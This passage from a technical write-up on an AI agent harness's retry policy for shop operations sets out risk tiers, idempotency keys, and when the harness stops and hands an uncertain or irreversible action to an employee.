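| R1: reversible, little impact | Retry under the same key | Check first, resend if the effect is missing, and remove any duplicate later |
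| R2: affects outsiders, money or privacy | Retry under the same key | Check first, resend only with proof that the first request ended without effect, and otherwise stop and ask |
| R3: destructive or hard to reverse | Retry under the same key while the approval stands | Stop and ask |

Where the service honours keys, the risk tier mostly affects whether the call may run at all. Without a key, the tier also determines how much uncertainty the shop accepts before a retry. Mansoor and colleagues note that checking without a key leaves a small window for duplicates. The shop can accept that risk for a warehouse reservation, which it can cancel, but not for a $4,000 refund.

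"Retry under the same key" applies only if the key still protects the call under the rule from Liu and colleagues. The harness should use the right-hand column if the arguments have changed, the key has expired, or the first attempt carried no key. An empty refund list doesn't count as the proof required for R2.

Some calls have a high tier but are harmless to repeat. An export of all customer addresses is R2 because of the data it exposes, but it changes nothing. The harness can retry such a call freely if the same recipient gets the same data and any approval it needed is still valid. The same goes for naturally idempotent writes, such as setting a ticket's status to "closed".

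"Stop and ask" means the harness blocks further attempts and passes the case to an employee as an unknown outcome, not as an ordinary approval request. Agents in one of Li's experiments had similar instructions to escalate an action they couldn't confirm or report it as uncertain.

The policy depends on how the shop defines its tiers. *Can You Undo It?* uses five classes, R0 to R4, and by default requires approval from R2 upwards. The shop instead lets R2 calls run and notifies an employee. The paper also warns that having a refund or delete function doesn't prove that an action's consequences are limited. The shop should therefore create a duplicate on a test account and confirm that removing it leaves nothing behind before putting a tool in the R1 row.
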